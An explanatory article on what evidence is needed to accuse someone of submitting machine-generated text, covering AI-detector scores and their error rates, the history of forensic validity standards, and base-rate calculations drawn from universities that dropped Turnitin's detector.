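# Standards of evidence for accusing someone of submitting machine-generated text

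## What an accusation of machine authorship has to prove

An accusation of machine authorship is a claim that someone passed off text from a large language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as their own writing. Teachers bring such accusations against students, publishers against authors, and moderators of online platforms against contributors. Many accusers rely on an AI-text detector, software that estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote a finished text, or how much of the text it wrote. Others rely on a sense that the prose sounds wrong. An accusation can lead to a deleted post, a failed course or a lost book contract.

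Schnell's *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a typical case. A biology student hands in a homework essay that is logically argued and fluent, perhaps a little too orderly. The instructor pastes it into a detector, which labels it "98% AI-generated". This does not mean there is a 98% chance that the student cheated, though most people would read it that way.

### What the percentage stands for

Detector companies use percentages to report different quantities. Turnitin, whose software many schools already use to check for copying, reports a share of the "qualifying" text. According to its guide for instructors, *Using the AI Writing Report*, this means prose sentences in paragraphs and excludes things like bullet points and tables. In a 1,500-word lab report with 600 words of such prose, a score of 98% would refer to about 590 words. Pangram, a newer detector company, also reports a share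 of the text. According to its *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026), a 30% score on a ten-page paper means that roughly three pages show patterns typical of a language model.

GPTZero, a competitor, instead gives the whole document one label (AI, Mixed or Human) and a percentage that shows the model's confidence in that label. A result of "100% AI" therefore does not mean that a machine wrote every sentence. The help page *Human-Written Content Flagged as AI*, for the detector Originality.ai, likewise describes the score as a confidence signal and warns against reading it as a percentage of words. So if a student wrote half an essay and a chatbot wrote the other half, a Turnitin score of 50% and a GPTZero result of "Mixed, 98%" could both be correct.

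The figure could also be a raw model score. Many detectors end their calculation with a number between 0 and 1, and multiplying it by 100 makes it look like a probability. It is one only if, among all the texts that score 98, about 98 in 100 were machine-generated. GPTZero does attach error rates to its verdicts: under 2% for "highly confident", around 10% for "moderately confident" and 14% or more for "uncertain". But Schnell points out that a figure calibrated on one mixture of texts may not hold in a classroom where the base rate, the share of machine-generated texts among those being checked, is much lower or higher.

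### Resemblance, production and conduct

An instructor who acts on the 98% is making three claims: that the essay has features machine output tends to have, that a language model generated it, and that the student broke a rule that applied to it. Schnell describes a similar series of inferences and stresses that each one needs evidence beyond what supports the one before. A detector's score is direct evidence for the first claim. It supports the second only to the extent that people rarely write text with the same features. It cannot establish the third, because the essay's text doesn't show what rule applied.

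A text's resemblance to machine writing can change with no machine involved. *Style as a Confound* (2026) covers 135,389 pairs of academic documents from a professional editing service, some of them from before ChatGPT existed. After editing, the documents' AI scores fell on some of the 13 detectors and rose on others. For seven detectors, the shift was big enough to matter in practice.

The difficulty of proving that a machine produced the text, and that the accused student did something wrong, depends on the machine's part in the writing. Machine production is clearest when a student types the essay question into a chatbot and submits the answer unchanged. Even then, whether the student did something wrong depends on the assignment, since an instructor may have told the class to generate an essay and annotate its mistakes. In a group project, it also depends on which member pasted the paragraphs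 in.

Suppose a student works out the argument, writes a draft and asks a model to improve the prose. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite 642 published abstracts to read better, then ran the results through Pangram and GPTZero. The detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the rewritten abstracts, depending on the detector and the age of the abstract, but none of the untouched originals from 2013 to 2015. I think those flags had some basis, because a machine had reworked the sentences, but the research and the argument still belonged to the people who wrote the papers.

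*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) explains why nobody can divide a text between a person and a model when the model has paraphrased what the person wrote. The person's ideas run through every sentence the model produced, so it makes no sense to label single words "human" or "machine". If the person writes one paragraph and the model writes the next, by contrast, each word has an identifiable source.

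A student might draft a biology essay in Portuguese and have a model translate it into English. The model chose every English word, but the examples, the order of the argument and any mistakes in the biology are the student's. The claim that a machine produced the essay is true of the wording but false of nearly everything a biology instructor is grading. In an English composition course, the same use of a model could clearly break the rules. Pangram lists translation among the ordinary reasons for an "AI-assisted" score, along with Grammarly (a writing assistant) and requests to smooth out paragraphs.

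Grammar correction is the mildest case, and it can still set off a detector. For *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) took 300 texts that people had written before language models were widely used and had several models polish them to different degrees. In one diary entry, the lightest polish changed mostly commas and capital letters. After "extremely minor" edits by Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, the detector ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the texts, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%. Those models and detectors are old now, and Pangram has since introduced graded labels that run from fully human through light and moderate assistance to fully AI-generated. A graded label helps establish how a text was produced, but whether a corrected comma counts as forbidden help still depends on the rule.

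Schools need to define "AI-generated" before anyone can determine whether an accusation is true. Schnell lists several possible definitions: any machine-produced words in the final document, a majority of machine-produced words, a machine-written first draft, or a main argument that came from the model. A student could break a rule under one of these definitions but not the others.

### How a detector arrives at a score

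One family of detectors measures predictability. A language model works by assigning a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. A detector can run the same calculation over someone else's text and check how well the model would have guessed it. The usual summary is perplexity, which GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* explains as a measure of how likely an AI model would have been to choose exactly those words. For a text of n words,

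perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) × Σ log p(word | earlier words) ]

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually appeared. Suppose a model gives every word in "She washed the dirty dishes" a probability of one half. The perplexity is 2. Replace "dishes" with "trombone", at a probability of 1 in 2,000, and the perplexity rises to about 8. (These probabilities are invented for the example.)

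Models tend to pick words to which they assign high probability, so their output tends to have low perplexity, but so does a lot of human writing. Schnell mentions people writing in a second language, who may rely on familiar constructions, and technical fields with standard formulations. Famous documents can also have low perplexity. Emi and Spero (2024) note in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* that perplexity methods fail on the Declaration of Independence because language models were trained on it. Later methods refine the idea. Binoculars compares perplexity across two models, and DetectGPT compares the probability of a passage with that of slightly altered versions.

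The other family consists of classifiers. Developers label texts "human" or "machine" and train a neural network to tell them apart. Emi and Spero, who work at Pangram, started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. For a human essay, for example, they asked a language model to suggest a title and then write a new essay under it, so that the two essays differed in authorship but as little as possible in topic. After a first round of training, they ran the classifier on more human text, made machine counterparts for the documents it misclassified as machine-generated, and trained it again.

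What a classifier learns depends on those labels and on the texts used to train it. Thai and colleagues trained theirs on how far a model's edits had moved a text from the human original, so its score estimates the amount of editing. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained models on linguistic features from two standard test collections and found that markedly different features drove the predictions in each. The models did well on texts from their own collection and much worse elsewhere. A classifier with a high accuracy figure may therefore have learned to recognise a data set, with its particular genres and text lengths, more than machine authorship.

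### From a score to a flag

Somebody has to choose a threshold to turn a detector's score into an accusation. The detector then flags every text that scores above it. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, and sensitivity is the share of machine-generated texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both the false-positive rate and sensitivity.

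A detector's false positive rate depends on whether it is measured per document or per sentence. Pudasaini and colleagues cite Turnitin's own figures as below 1% for whole documents and below 4% for single sentences. At nearly 4%, the software could easily highlight one or two sentences in a 50-sentence essay written entirely by a human. Neither rate is the probability that a flagged student is innocent, which also depends on the share of submissions that are machine-generated.

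There is no natural place to put the threshold. When Emi and Spero compared detectors, they set it to flag 1% of human texts. Saha and Feizi chose the threshold that gave each detector the highest overall accuracy, which produced false-positive rates from 1% to 8%. Karr and colleagues used 0.5. Turnitin shows an asterisk in place of any score from 1% to 19%, because it found more false positives in that range during testing. But moving the threshold does little to separate edited text from generated text. When Karr and colleagues raised it from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of recent rewritten abstracts that Pangram flagged fell only from 85% to 80%, and GPTZero's share barely changed.

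A threshold that works for long texts can also misfire on short ones. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out by how much for detectors that average a score over all the words. An average over few words scatters more widely, so more human texts land above the line by chance. If the typical human score stays the same at every length, then

false-positive rate at length n = 1 − Φ( z × √(n/n₀) )

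where n₀ is the length at which the developer set the threshold, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 2.33 for a 1% rate. At half the original length the 1% becomes about 5%, and at a quarter it becomes about 12%. Janga and Zhan then tried real detectors. With a threshold meant to give 5% on passages of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), Binoculars flagged 29% of human passages of 10 tokens. A simpler detector went the other way and flagged about 1%, because the typical score of human text fell at short lengths, and the price was lost sensitivity. Turnitin requires at least 300 words of prose before it produces a report.

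Better engineering can reduce these errors, but only down to a limit. Schnell considers the best possible detector, one that uses the exact probability of every text under human and machine authorship, and applies it to a set of texts that is half human and half machine. Its error rate is ½ × (1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, ranges from 0 when every text is equally likely to come from either source to 1 when no text could come from both. With a TV of 0.9, this detector gets 5% of texts wrong.

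### Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof, the duty to produce the evidence, normally lies with the accuser, so the instructor has to show that the student broke the rule. An instructor who presents a detector's score and asks the student to prove their innocence has shifted that burden to the student, often without noticing.

The standard of proof is how sure a decision-maker must be before finding against someone. "More likely than not" requires better than even odds and is the usual standard in civil lawsuits. "Clear and convincing" evidence must show that the claim is highly probable, and American courts require it in some more serious civil matters, such as ending a parent's rights over a child. "Beyond reasonable doubt" is the standard for criminal convictions. Schools and universities commonly use "more likely than not" in misconduct cases, though some require clear and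 convincing evidence. Publishers and online platforms often state no standard, so an accused author doesn't know how much doubt would be enough to prevent a finding against them.

Even the lowest standard, "more likely than not", is harder to meet when an accusation contains several claims. Suppose a panel is 80% sure that a model wrote the essay and 60% sure that, if it did, this use broke the course rules. Each figure meets the standard, but the chance that both claims are true is only 48%, which does not. Civil courts often test each element separately and accept this oddity. A school panel that never separates the claims will probably miss the problem, and a detector score of 98% makes it easy to overlook whether the use broke the rules.

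### What can count as evidence

Evidence of machine authorship can come from the finished text, including detector scores and cruder signs such as references to books that do not exist or a chatbot's stock reply left in by accident. It can also come from the judgement of a teacher, editor or moderator, perhaps after comparing the text with the person's earlier work. The reader can also question the writer. Schnell favours this because an instructor can ask why the student chose an example and follow up on the answer, whereas scanning a finished essay again adds nothing new. But an oral exam mostly tests understanding, and nerves or weak spoken English can distort the result.

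Process records, such as drafts, version histories, keystroke logs and chatbot logs, show how a text was written. They are more direct evidence than style of how the text was produced and what the student did. A chatbot log, for example, can show whether the student asked for a proofread or an essay. But people can fake some of these records, and an honest writer may have kept none. A system can also mark text as it generates it. The main example is the watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that lets someone recognise its output later. A signed record made when the text is produced can also document its origin, but a valid signature does not guarantee that the recorded history is true or complete.

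Even the detector companies do not present their scores as sufficient evidence. Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* describes the score as a single data point for an educator to weigh with other information, and GPTZero advises against punishing a student on a detection result alone.

Accusations of copying are easier to prove, and some of the trust that schools place in AI-text detectors may carry over from those cases. When plagiarism software reports a match, the instructor can put the essay next to the source. The software's error rate then hardly matters, because the panel can check the match itself. A chatbot usually writes a new text for each request, so there is no earlier document to compare with the essay, and running the same prompt again will generally give different words. GPTZero also distinguishes its plagiarism check, which looks for matching text, from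 AI detection, which is a prediction. An accuser whose only evidence is that prediction is asking the panel to trust the method, and so has to show how often the method is wrong.

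## How forensic science came to demand measured error rates

Courts relied on forensic matching for most of the twentieth century before anyone measured how often it was wrong. An examiner compared a trace from a crime scene, such as a fingerprint, a hair or the scratches on a bullet, with a sample from a suspect and told the jury whether they matched. The jurors could not repeat the comparison, so they had to trust the method, as a misconduct panel does when its only evidence is a detector's score.

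*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of senior scientists, wrote it for Barack Obama. The council quotes a 1984 Justice Department manual that called fingerprinting infallible. Examiners used to testify that the method always gave the right answer when applied correctly, so any mistake was a human error and the method's own error rate was zero. By that reasoning, no mistake could count against the method. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the error rate was one in 11 million cases. Mock jurors in one study estimated the false-positive rate at 1 in 5.5 million.

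DNA testing revealed that forensic experts had overstated the certainty of other methods, though its own early methods were also flawed. Laboratories in the late 1980s had no validated rules for deciding when two DNA patterns matched, and in 1989 a New York court refused to admit DNA evidence. Scientists from inside and outside forensics then developed reliable procedures. This allowed lawyers to use DNA to check old convictions, and by 2016 it had cleared 342 people. In many of those cases, an expert had wrongly told the jury that similar hairs, bullets or bitemarks tied the defendant to the crime with high certainty.

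Kirk Odom went to prison for a 1981 rape and robbery after a woman identified him and an FBI specialist testified that a hair on her nightgown was consistent with his. DNA tests about 30 years later showed that the hair was not his, and a judge overturned the conviction in 2012.

### Daubert and the slow response to it

For much of this period, American judges mainly asked whether the relevant field accepted a method, a test that came from a 1923 ruling on an early lie detector. Fingerprint examiners naturally accepted fingerprinting. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a dispute over whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told federal judges to examine the method itself. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, lists the factors they consider:

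- whether people can test the technique
- whether its supporters have published it and put it through peer review
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people apply it
- how widely the relevant scientific community accepts it

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended this approach to experts whose knowledge is technical rather than scientific. Some state courts still use the 1923 test.

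Judges weigh the Daubert factors together, so a method with no known error rate can still get into court because it has a long history and many practitioners. Sixteen years after Daubert, a 2009 report by the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US national academies, found that courts were still hearing much forensic evidence "without any meaningful scientific validation". According to PCAST, the council blamed fragmented laboratories, a lack of common standards and a shortage of good research, rather than a few bad analysts.

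### Two kinds of validity

PCAST turned that complaint into two requirements. The first, foundational validity, concerns the method. Studies must show that it is accurate, that the same examiner would reach the same answer again, and that other examiners would reach it too. They must also measure how often the method fails, and that rate must be low enough for the intended use. More than one group must test the method, under conditions like those of real cases.

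The second requirement, validity as applied, concerns the case at hand. The examiner must have shown in tests that they can use the method, and must have used it properly this time, with notes that others can check. They must also claim no more than the studies support, so if a method has a false-positive rate of 1 in 50, they must not imply that the rate is lower.

Experience, professional certificates and agreement among colleagues cannot replace tests that measure how often a method is wrong. Without an estimate of accuracy, the council wrote, a statement that two samples are similar has "no probative value, and considerable potential for prejudicial impact". The same reasoning applies to a detector's finding that an essay resembles machine output.

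When a method depends on human judgement, as fingerprint comparison does, the council accepts only black-box studies, in which many examiners judge samples of known origin and researchers count their mistakes, regardless of how the examiners reasoned. Researchers can validate an objective method, such as standard DNA analysis, one step at a time. An AI-text detector runs without human judgement, but nobody can check the steps inside its neural network individually, so it also needs black-box testing.

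The council's verdicts on seven methods varied widely:

| Method | Finding in 2016 |
|---|---|
| DNA from one or two people | Valid; laboratory mistakes are a much bigger risk than chance matches |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Valid for some software, with up to three contributors who each supply at least 20% of the DNA |
| Fingerprints | Valid, but with more false positives than jurors probably expect |
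| Firearms | Not yet established; one suitable study, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 66 |
| Hair | Not established by the studies that the Justice Department cited |
| Matching a print to one particular shoe | No suitable studies |
| Bitemarks | Far from valid; false-positive rates typically above 10% |

### What examiners told juries about hair

In 2012 the Justice Department and the FBI began reviewing old testimony about hairs compared under a microscope. They worked with the Innocence Project, which seeks to free wrongly convicted people, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). Biometric Update's *FBI made forensic errors in hair analysis for decades* reports that nearly 3,000 cases might have involved such evidence. The cases dated from before 2000, when DNA testing of hair became routine at the FBI (NACDL, 2015).

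By March 2015 the reviewers had examined about 500 cases. NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project* reports that in 268 of them an examiner had given trial testimony that pointed to the defendant's guilt, and that in 257 of those 268 (96%) the testimony contained erroneous statements. At least 35 defendants had received the death penalty, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of their cases. The Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015) reports that 26 of 28 FBI analysts had made erroneous statements in testimony or reports.

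The 96% measures overstatements, not wrong matches, since an examiner could exaggerate the evidence even if the hair did come from the defendant. For wrong matches, PCAST cited a 2002 study in which FBI scientists ran mitochondrial DNA tests on hairs from old cases. Examiners had called the hairs indistinguishable in 80 cases, and in nine of those (11%) the DNA came from different people. Since relatives on the mother's side share mitochondrial DNA, the test may have missed other wrong matches. The 11% is the share of declared matches that were wrong, which is not a false-positive rate because it depends partly on how often the police had the right suspect.

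### Counting fingerprint errors

The FBI Laboratory responded to the 2009 report by testing fingerprint examiners. In a study published in 2011, 169 examiners each judged 100 pairs of prints, drawn from a pool of 520 pairs from the same finger and 224 pairs from different fingers. To make the different-finger pairs hard, the researchers had searched a database of 58 million prints for close lookalikes. Examiners could call a pair a match, a non-match or inconclusive. They gave 3,628 definite answers on different-finger pairs and wrongly declared a match in six of them, a rate of 0.17%. They correctly identified 92.5% of the pairs from the same finger.

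PCAST found only one other study with a suitable design. In 2014, the Miami-Dade Police Department in Florida reported 42 false matches in 995 definite answers, or 1 in 24. The pairs in this study should have been easier, since nobody had searched a large database for lookalikes. The researchers suspected that 35 of the 42 were clerical errors, and excluding those would have lowered the rate to 1 in 137. The council counted them because researchers should not discard errors after the fact. In a real case, a clerical error could also put an innocent person's name in the report.

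The council recommended telling jurors the upper end of the 95% confidence range along with the measured error rate, because a study of limited size can, by luck, record fewer errors than the method usually makes. The measured rate was 1 in 604 in the FBI study, with an upper end of 1 in 306, and 1 in 24 in the Miami-Dade study, with an upper end of 1 in 18.

The effect is easiest to see when a study records no errors at all. If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent comparisons without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

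upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

When the FBI researchers retested 75 of their examiners about seven months later, they found no false matches in 476 definite answers. The true rate could have been as high as 3/476, or about 1 in 160. An early pilot study had no counted errors in 14 comparisons, so its true rate could have been as high as 1 in 5. By the same arithmetic, a detector company that tests 300 human-written essays and flags none has shown only that its false-positive rate is probably below 1%. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, it would need to test about 3,000 essays with no false flags.

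### How to count "inconclusive"

In the FBI study, examiners answered "inconclusive" 455 times when comparing usable prints from different fingers. PCAST left those answers out of its main figures because fingerprint evidence against a defendant usually comes from a definite conclusion. Counting them as correct would lower the false-positive rate from 1 in 604 to 1 in 681, while counting them all as errors would raise the error rate to 11%. For the Miami-Dade study, the corresponding figures are 1 in 33 and 32%.

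Some critics want to count inconclusive answers as errors when the print was clear enough for a definite answer, though few people would count all of them. Examiners in a study usually know they are being tested. They can call every hard pair inconclusive, and the published error rate then covers mostly the easy ones. The same examiners may feel more pressure to decide in a real case. An inconclusive answer can also hurt an innocent suspect whom a clear print should have ruled out. Defenders of the usual practice, which doesn't count inconclusive answers as errors, reply that "inconclusive" is the correct answer for a smudged print and that penalising it would push examiners to guess.

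Publishing all the counts avoids much of the dispute, since readers can then calculate whichever rate they need. Detector companies face the same choice. Turnitin's asterisk for low scores and GPTZero's "uncertain" label work somewhat like inconclusive answers, and a company can change its reported accuracy by including or excluding these texts.

### When examiners know too much

After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, an FBI examiner declared with "100 percent certainty" that a fingerprint from the investigation belonged to Brandon Mayfield of Portland, Oregon. The Spanish police could not confirm the match, which turned out to be wrong. A later inquiry found that the examiner had reinterpreted five of the seven features first marked in the print, so that they fitted Mayfield's finger better.

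In a 2006 experiment, the cognitive scientist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave five fingerprint examiners pairs of prints they had judged to match in real cases five years earlier. The researchers led the examiners to believe these were the prints from the notorious Madrid error, but told them to ignore that information. Four of the five no longer judged the prints to match.

PCAST acknowledges that five examiners are too few to show how often this happens, and a small 2009 study had a different result. Researchers at a forensics conference gave some examiners information meant to bias them. Those examiners made no false matches in 69 definite answers, while the control group made one in 43. The information may have made them more careful.

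There is better evidence that seeing a known print changes what examiners see in the unknown one. FBI scientists found that examiners often changed the features they had marked after they saw an apparently matching print. British examiners, who once needed 16 matching points, described how they would "tease the points out" after they had privately made up their minds. An instructor who sees a detector score of 98% and then rereads the essay for signs of a chatbot runs the same risk of letting the score shape the second reading and then mistaking that reading for corroboration.

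The council recommends that examiners record what they see in the crime-scene print before they look at a suspect's, and that laboratories not tell them irrelevant facts, such as whether the suspect confessed. A second examiner should not know what the first concluded. The second examiner also needs to receive some cases in which the first found no match, or they could guess the first examiner's conclusion from being asked.

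### From "match" to likelihood ratios

Even an unbiased examiner can mislead through the wording of a result. "Match" suggests that the question is settled, and it can describe either a clear print or a barely usable one. "100% certain" implies an error rate of zero, which no laboratory test has.

Many forensic scientists would rather report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed similarities are if the two samples share a source than if they do not. A fingerprint examiner does not know the other evidence, such as the defendant's alibi, and so cannot say how likely it is that the defendant left the print. The examiner reports only the strength of the fingerprint evidence, and the jury combines it with everything else. For an essay, the ratio would be how many times more often a detector gives the essay's score to machine-generated texts than to human-written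 ones.

A likelihood ratio still needs testing. PCAST (2017), an addendum to the council's report, describes a murder case in upstate New York in which two competing programs used likelihood ratios to analyse a DNA sample, about 1% of which may have come from the defendant, and reached different conclusions. The judge excluded this kind of evidence for lack of validity testing, and the defendant was later acquitted. Mark Perlin, who developed one of the programs, told the council that such tests were unnecessary because it was mathematically impossible for his software to implicate the wrong person. John Buckleton, who developed the other, said the tests were needed, and the council agreed with him. The mathematics was sound, but the software applied it to assumptions about DNA that could be wrong.

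### How practitioners replied

The Justice Department objected on the day the 2016 report came out, saying that the council had left out numerous published studies that seemed to meet its own criteria, and that this discredited the report. The council asked which studies these were. It received replies from 26 organisations and individuals, who cited more than 400 papers, but it had already reviewed the vast majority. In late December the department told the council it had no additional studies to offer.

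Other critics questioned whether testing was the only way to establish validity. According to PCAST, many forensic organisations argued that experience, training, professional standards or research on how much features vary could also establish it, but none explained how these would show how often examiners were wrong. A standards committee for hair and similar materials conceded that the error rate for hair comparison was unknown, but said this did not make the field less scientific. PCAST replied that, without any evidence about false positives, hair comparison lacked a scientific foundation.

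The fingerprint standards committee compared its field with medicine, where doctors often treat patients on the basis of experience. The council pointed out that doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, neither of which is true when someone is accused. The committee also worried that black-box studies would use up scarce research money that could help replace human judgement with objective measurement, which I think was a stronger argument. The council largely agreed in the case of fingerprints, where good error studies already existed.

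In older tests, firearms examiners sorted a whole set of bullets or cartridge cases, and the other items in such a set can reveal the answer. Examiners defended these tests because real investigations often begin with the same kind of sorting. In the worst designs, the correct gun was always among the options, and those studies understated the rates of false positives and inconclusive answers by more than 100-fold. A test of an AI-text detector can also be misleadingly easy, for example if its texts come from the same collection as the detector's training data.

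### Rules 702 and 707

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in US federal courts. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that proposes changes to these rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) why the judiciary amended Rule 702 in 2023. Many courts had left doubts about the reliability of expert evidence to the jury, when the judge should have resolved them before admitting it. The amended text makes clear that whoever offers an expert must show the judge that the testimony is more likely than not to meet the rule's reliability requirements. In the official note to the amendment, the committee also warned forensic experts against claiming 100% certainty for subjective methods.

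The rule does not clearly cover a machine's output when no expert presents it. Furman gives the example of facial recognition results offered by a witness who "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. An instructor who pastes an essay into a detector is in much the same position.

The proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by holding such output to the standards for expert testimony. After two hearings and more than 70 written comments, the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it. Under the revised draft, a party would normally have to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional cases, a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests and independent studies showing a low error rate. Under the draft note, the judge would consider whether anyone has tested the system in circumstances like those of the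 case, whether outsiders have evaluated it, and whether its training data represent the people concerned. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless an expert can show how the developers trained the system and that it makes few errors.

Opinion on the proposed rule is divided. The Justice Department believes that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and that the proposal addresses a speculative future need (Williams, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, 2026). LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association also calls it redundant. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

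Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule would need more than three years to take effect. The committee planned to consult technology experts in the autumn, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

### What a detector would have to show

None of these rules binds a school or a publisher, but the history behind them suggests what an accuser who relies on a detector should be able to produce:

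1. Independent tests on realistic texts. More than one group with no stake in the product should run it on writing of known origin that resembles the writing it will judge. For a first-year biology course, that means student lab reports and essays, including some by second-language writers and some that students corrected with ordinary grammar software. Mikros likewise wants tests to measure error and bias across diverse populations.

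2. Error rates with confidence intervals. The testers should report the false-positive rate and sensitivity at the threshold the school actually uses. They should also publish the number of texts behind each figure and the number of unclear results.

3. Stated limits of use. The developer should specify the languages, kinds of writing, text lengths and language models that the tests covered, and the version of the detector. The accuser then has to show that the disputed essay falls within those limits.

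4. Readers shielded from context. Anyone who gives a second opinion on the essay should write it down before learning the score, the student's name or a colleague's suspicions. They should also receive some essays that the detector did not flag, so that the request itself does not give the result away.

5. Restrained wording. An accuser could write: "The detector flagged this essay. In tests on similar student writing, it flagged 1 in 200 human-written essays, and the true rate could be as high as 1 in 90." (These numbers are invented.) "The essay is 98% AI-generated" would not be acceptable, and neither would "the software proves it".

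Detector companies already do some of this. Turnitin sets a minimum length, and GPTZero attaches error rates to its labels. But a company's own figures are not independent tests. The same demands apply to watermarks, and *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) found that none of the three methods it tested met more than two of the five Daubert factors.

### Where the comparison weakens

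A campus hearing cannot send anyone to prison and usually applies a lower standard of proof than a criminal trial, so a school could reasonably accept a higher error rate than a criminal court. PCAST holds that the acceptable rate depends on the context. However, an accused student often has no lawyer and no expert who could challenge the software, so the school has more reason to check the method itself.

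Even in criminal justice, the council's requirements apply only to evidence in court, and police may follow leads from less proven methods. By the same reasoning, an instructor could talk to a student because of a detector's score even if the detector did not meet all five requirements. The detector would have to meet them before the score could be grounds for a penalty.

A person's fingerprints stay much the same for life, so the 2011 FBI study is still informative. But a detector study from even a year ago may describe a product that has since changed and language models that few people still use. New models mainly affect a detector's sensitivity, because it may fail to recognise their output. The false-positive rate depends on human writing, which changes more slowly than models do, but a software update to the detector can change that rate at once.

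Repeating the tests at least takes much less work for detectors. The FBI needed 169 trained examiners for its study. A university with an archive of unpublished student essays from before ChatGPT could run thousands of them through each new version of a detector in a day.

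## Base rates and false flags at Washington State University

In February 2026, Washington State University (WSU) cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector, though it kept the company's plagiarism software. Vice provost Bill Davis explained why in a memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* (Davis, 2026). In autumn 2024, WSU had run the detector on 148,547 pieces of student work. Davis calculated that at a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector had probably flagged about 1,485 of them wrongly.

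Between 2023 and 2025, 33% of the hearing board cases about improper AI use ended with a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser's only evidence was a detector result. WSU does not allow a misconduct case to be based solely on a detector, and Davis said this would continue.

A post on the forum of the WSU Faculty Senate, *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, complained that the university had made the decision in the middle of a semester without consulting instructors. It also objected that the memo faulted the software for a use that WSU already prohibited. Some instructors had treated a high score only as a reason to look further, for example by comparing the essay with the student's earlier work. Davis replied that most of WSU's peer institutions had stopped using such tools because of false positives and the resulting complaints.

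Both sides were arguing about how much weight a flag should carry as evidence. That depends on how likely the flag is to be right, which cannot be determined from the figure of 1,485.

### What the estimate leaves out

Davis multiplied all 148,547 assignments by 1%, which treats every one of them as human-written. A false-positive rate applies only to the human-written ones. If N is the number of texts, π the base rate and α the false-positive rate, then

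expected false flags = N × (1 − π) × α

If a fifth of the assignments were machine-generated, the estimate falls to about 1,190. The choice of α matters more, since a rate of 2% would double the estimate. Davis, citing a law library's online guide, gave Turnitin's rate as 1–2%. Turnitin itself claimed a rate below 1%, but according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023), that figure applied to documents in which the software found more than 20% AI writing. A rate of 1% can't be assumed for detectors in general, because in *Style as a Confound*, false-positive rates on the same academic texts from 2018–2022 ranged from under 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the detector.

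Vanderbilt University had made the same calculation when it switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023. Vanderbilt's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) estimated that the tool could have mislabelled about 750 of the 75,000 papers that the university submitted to Turnitin in 2022. The assumption that people wrote all the papers themselves was nearly correct for that year, because ChatGPT only came out on 30 November. Almost every flag would therefore have been false, so the figure is a poor guide to any later year.

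WSU's instructors would have learned more from the total number of flags, which Davis does not give. If the detector flagged 3,000 assignments that term, up to half of the flags could have been wrong, but if it flagged 30,000, at most about one in 20 were wrong.

### The probability that a flag is right

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the probability that a flagged text really is machine-generated. Out of N texts, Nπ are machine-generated, and a detector with sensitivity s flags Nπs of them. It also flags N(1 − π)α human-written texts. The PPV is the share of all flags that fall in the first group:

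PPV = sπ / [sπ + α(1 − π)]

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the probability that a flagged essay is machine-generated. If a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% checks 1,000 essays, of which 50 are machine-generated, it will on average flag 45 of those 50 and 9.5 of the 950 human-written ones. About 83% of its flags (45 of 54.5) are therefore correct.

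The next table gives the PPV at other base rates and at a lower and a higher false-positive rate. Sensitivity is 90% throughout.

| Base rate | False-positive rate 0.5% | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 48% | 15% |
| 5% | 90% | 83% | 49% |
| 10% | 95% | 91% | 67% |
| 20% | 98% | 96% | 82% |
| 50% | 99% | 99% | 95% |

Schnell works through a similar example to show that a detector's PPV can change greatly while the detector stays the same. (He is the former provost of Dartmouth College. He resigned in October 2026 after a faculty committee found that he had used AI in his writing, according to ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026).)

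The same rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × s/α

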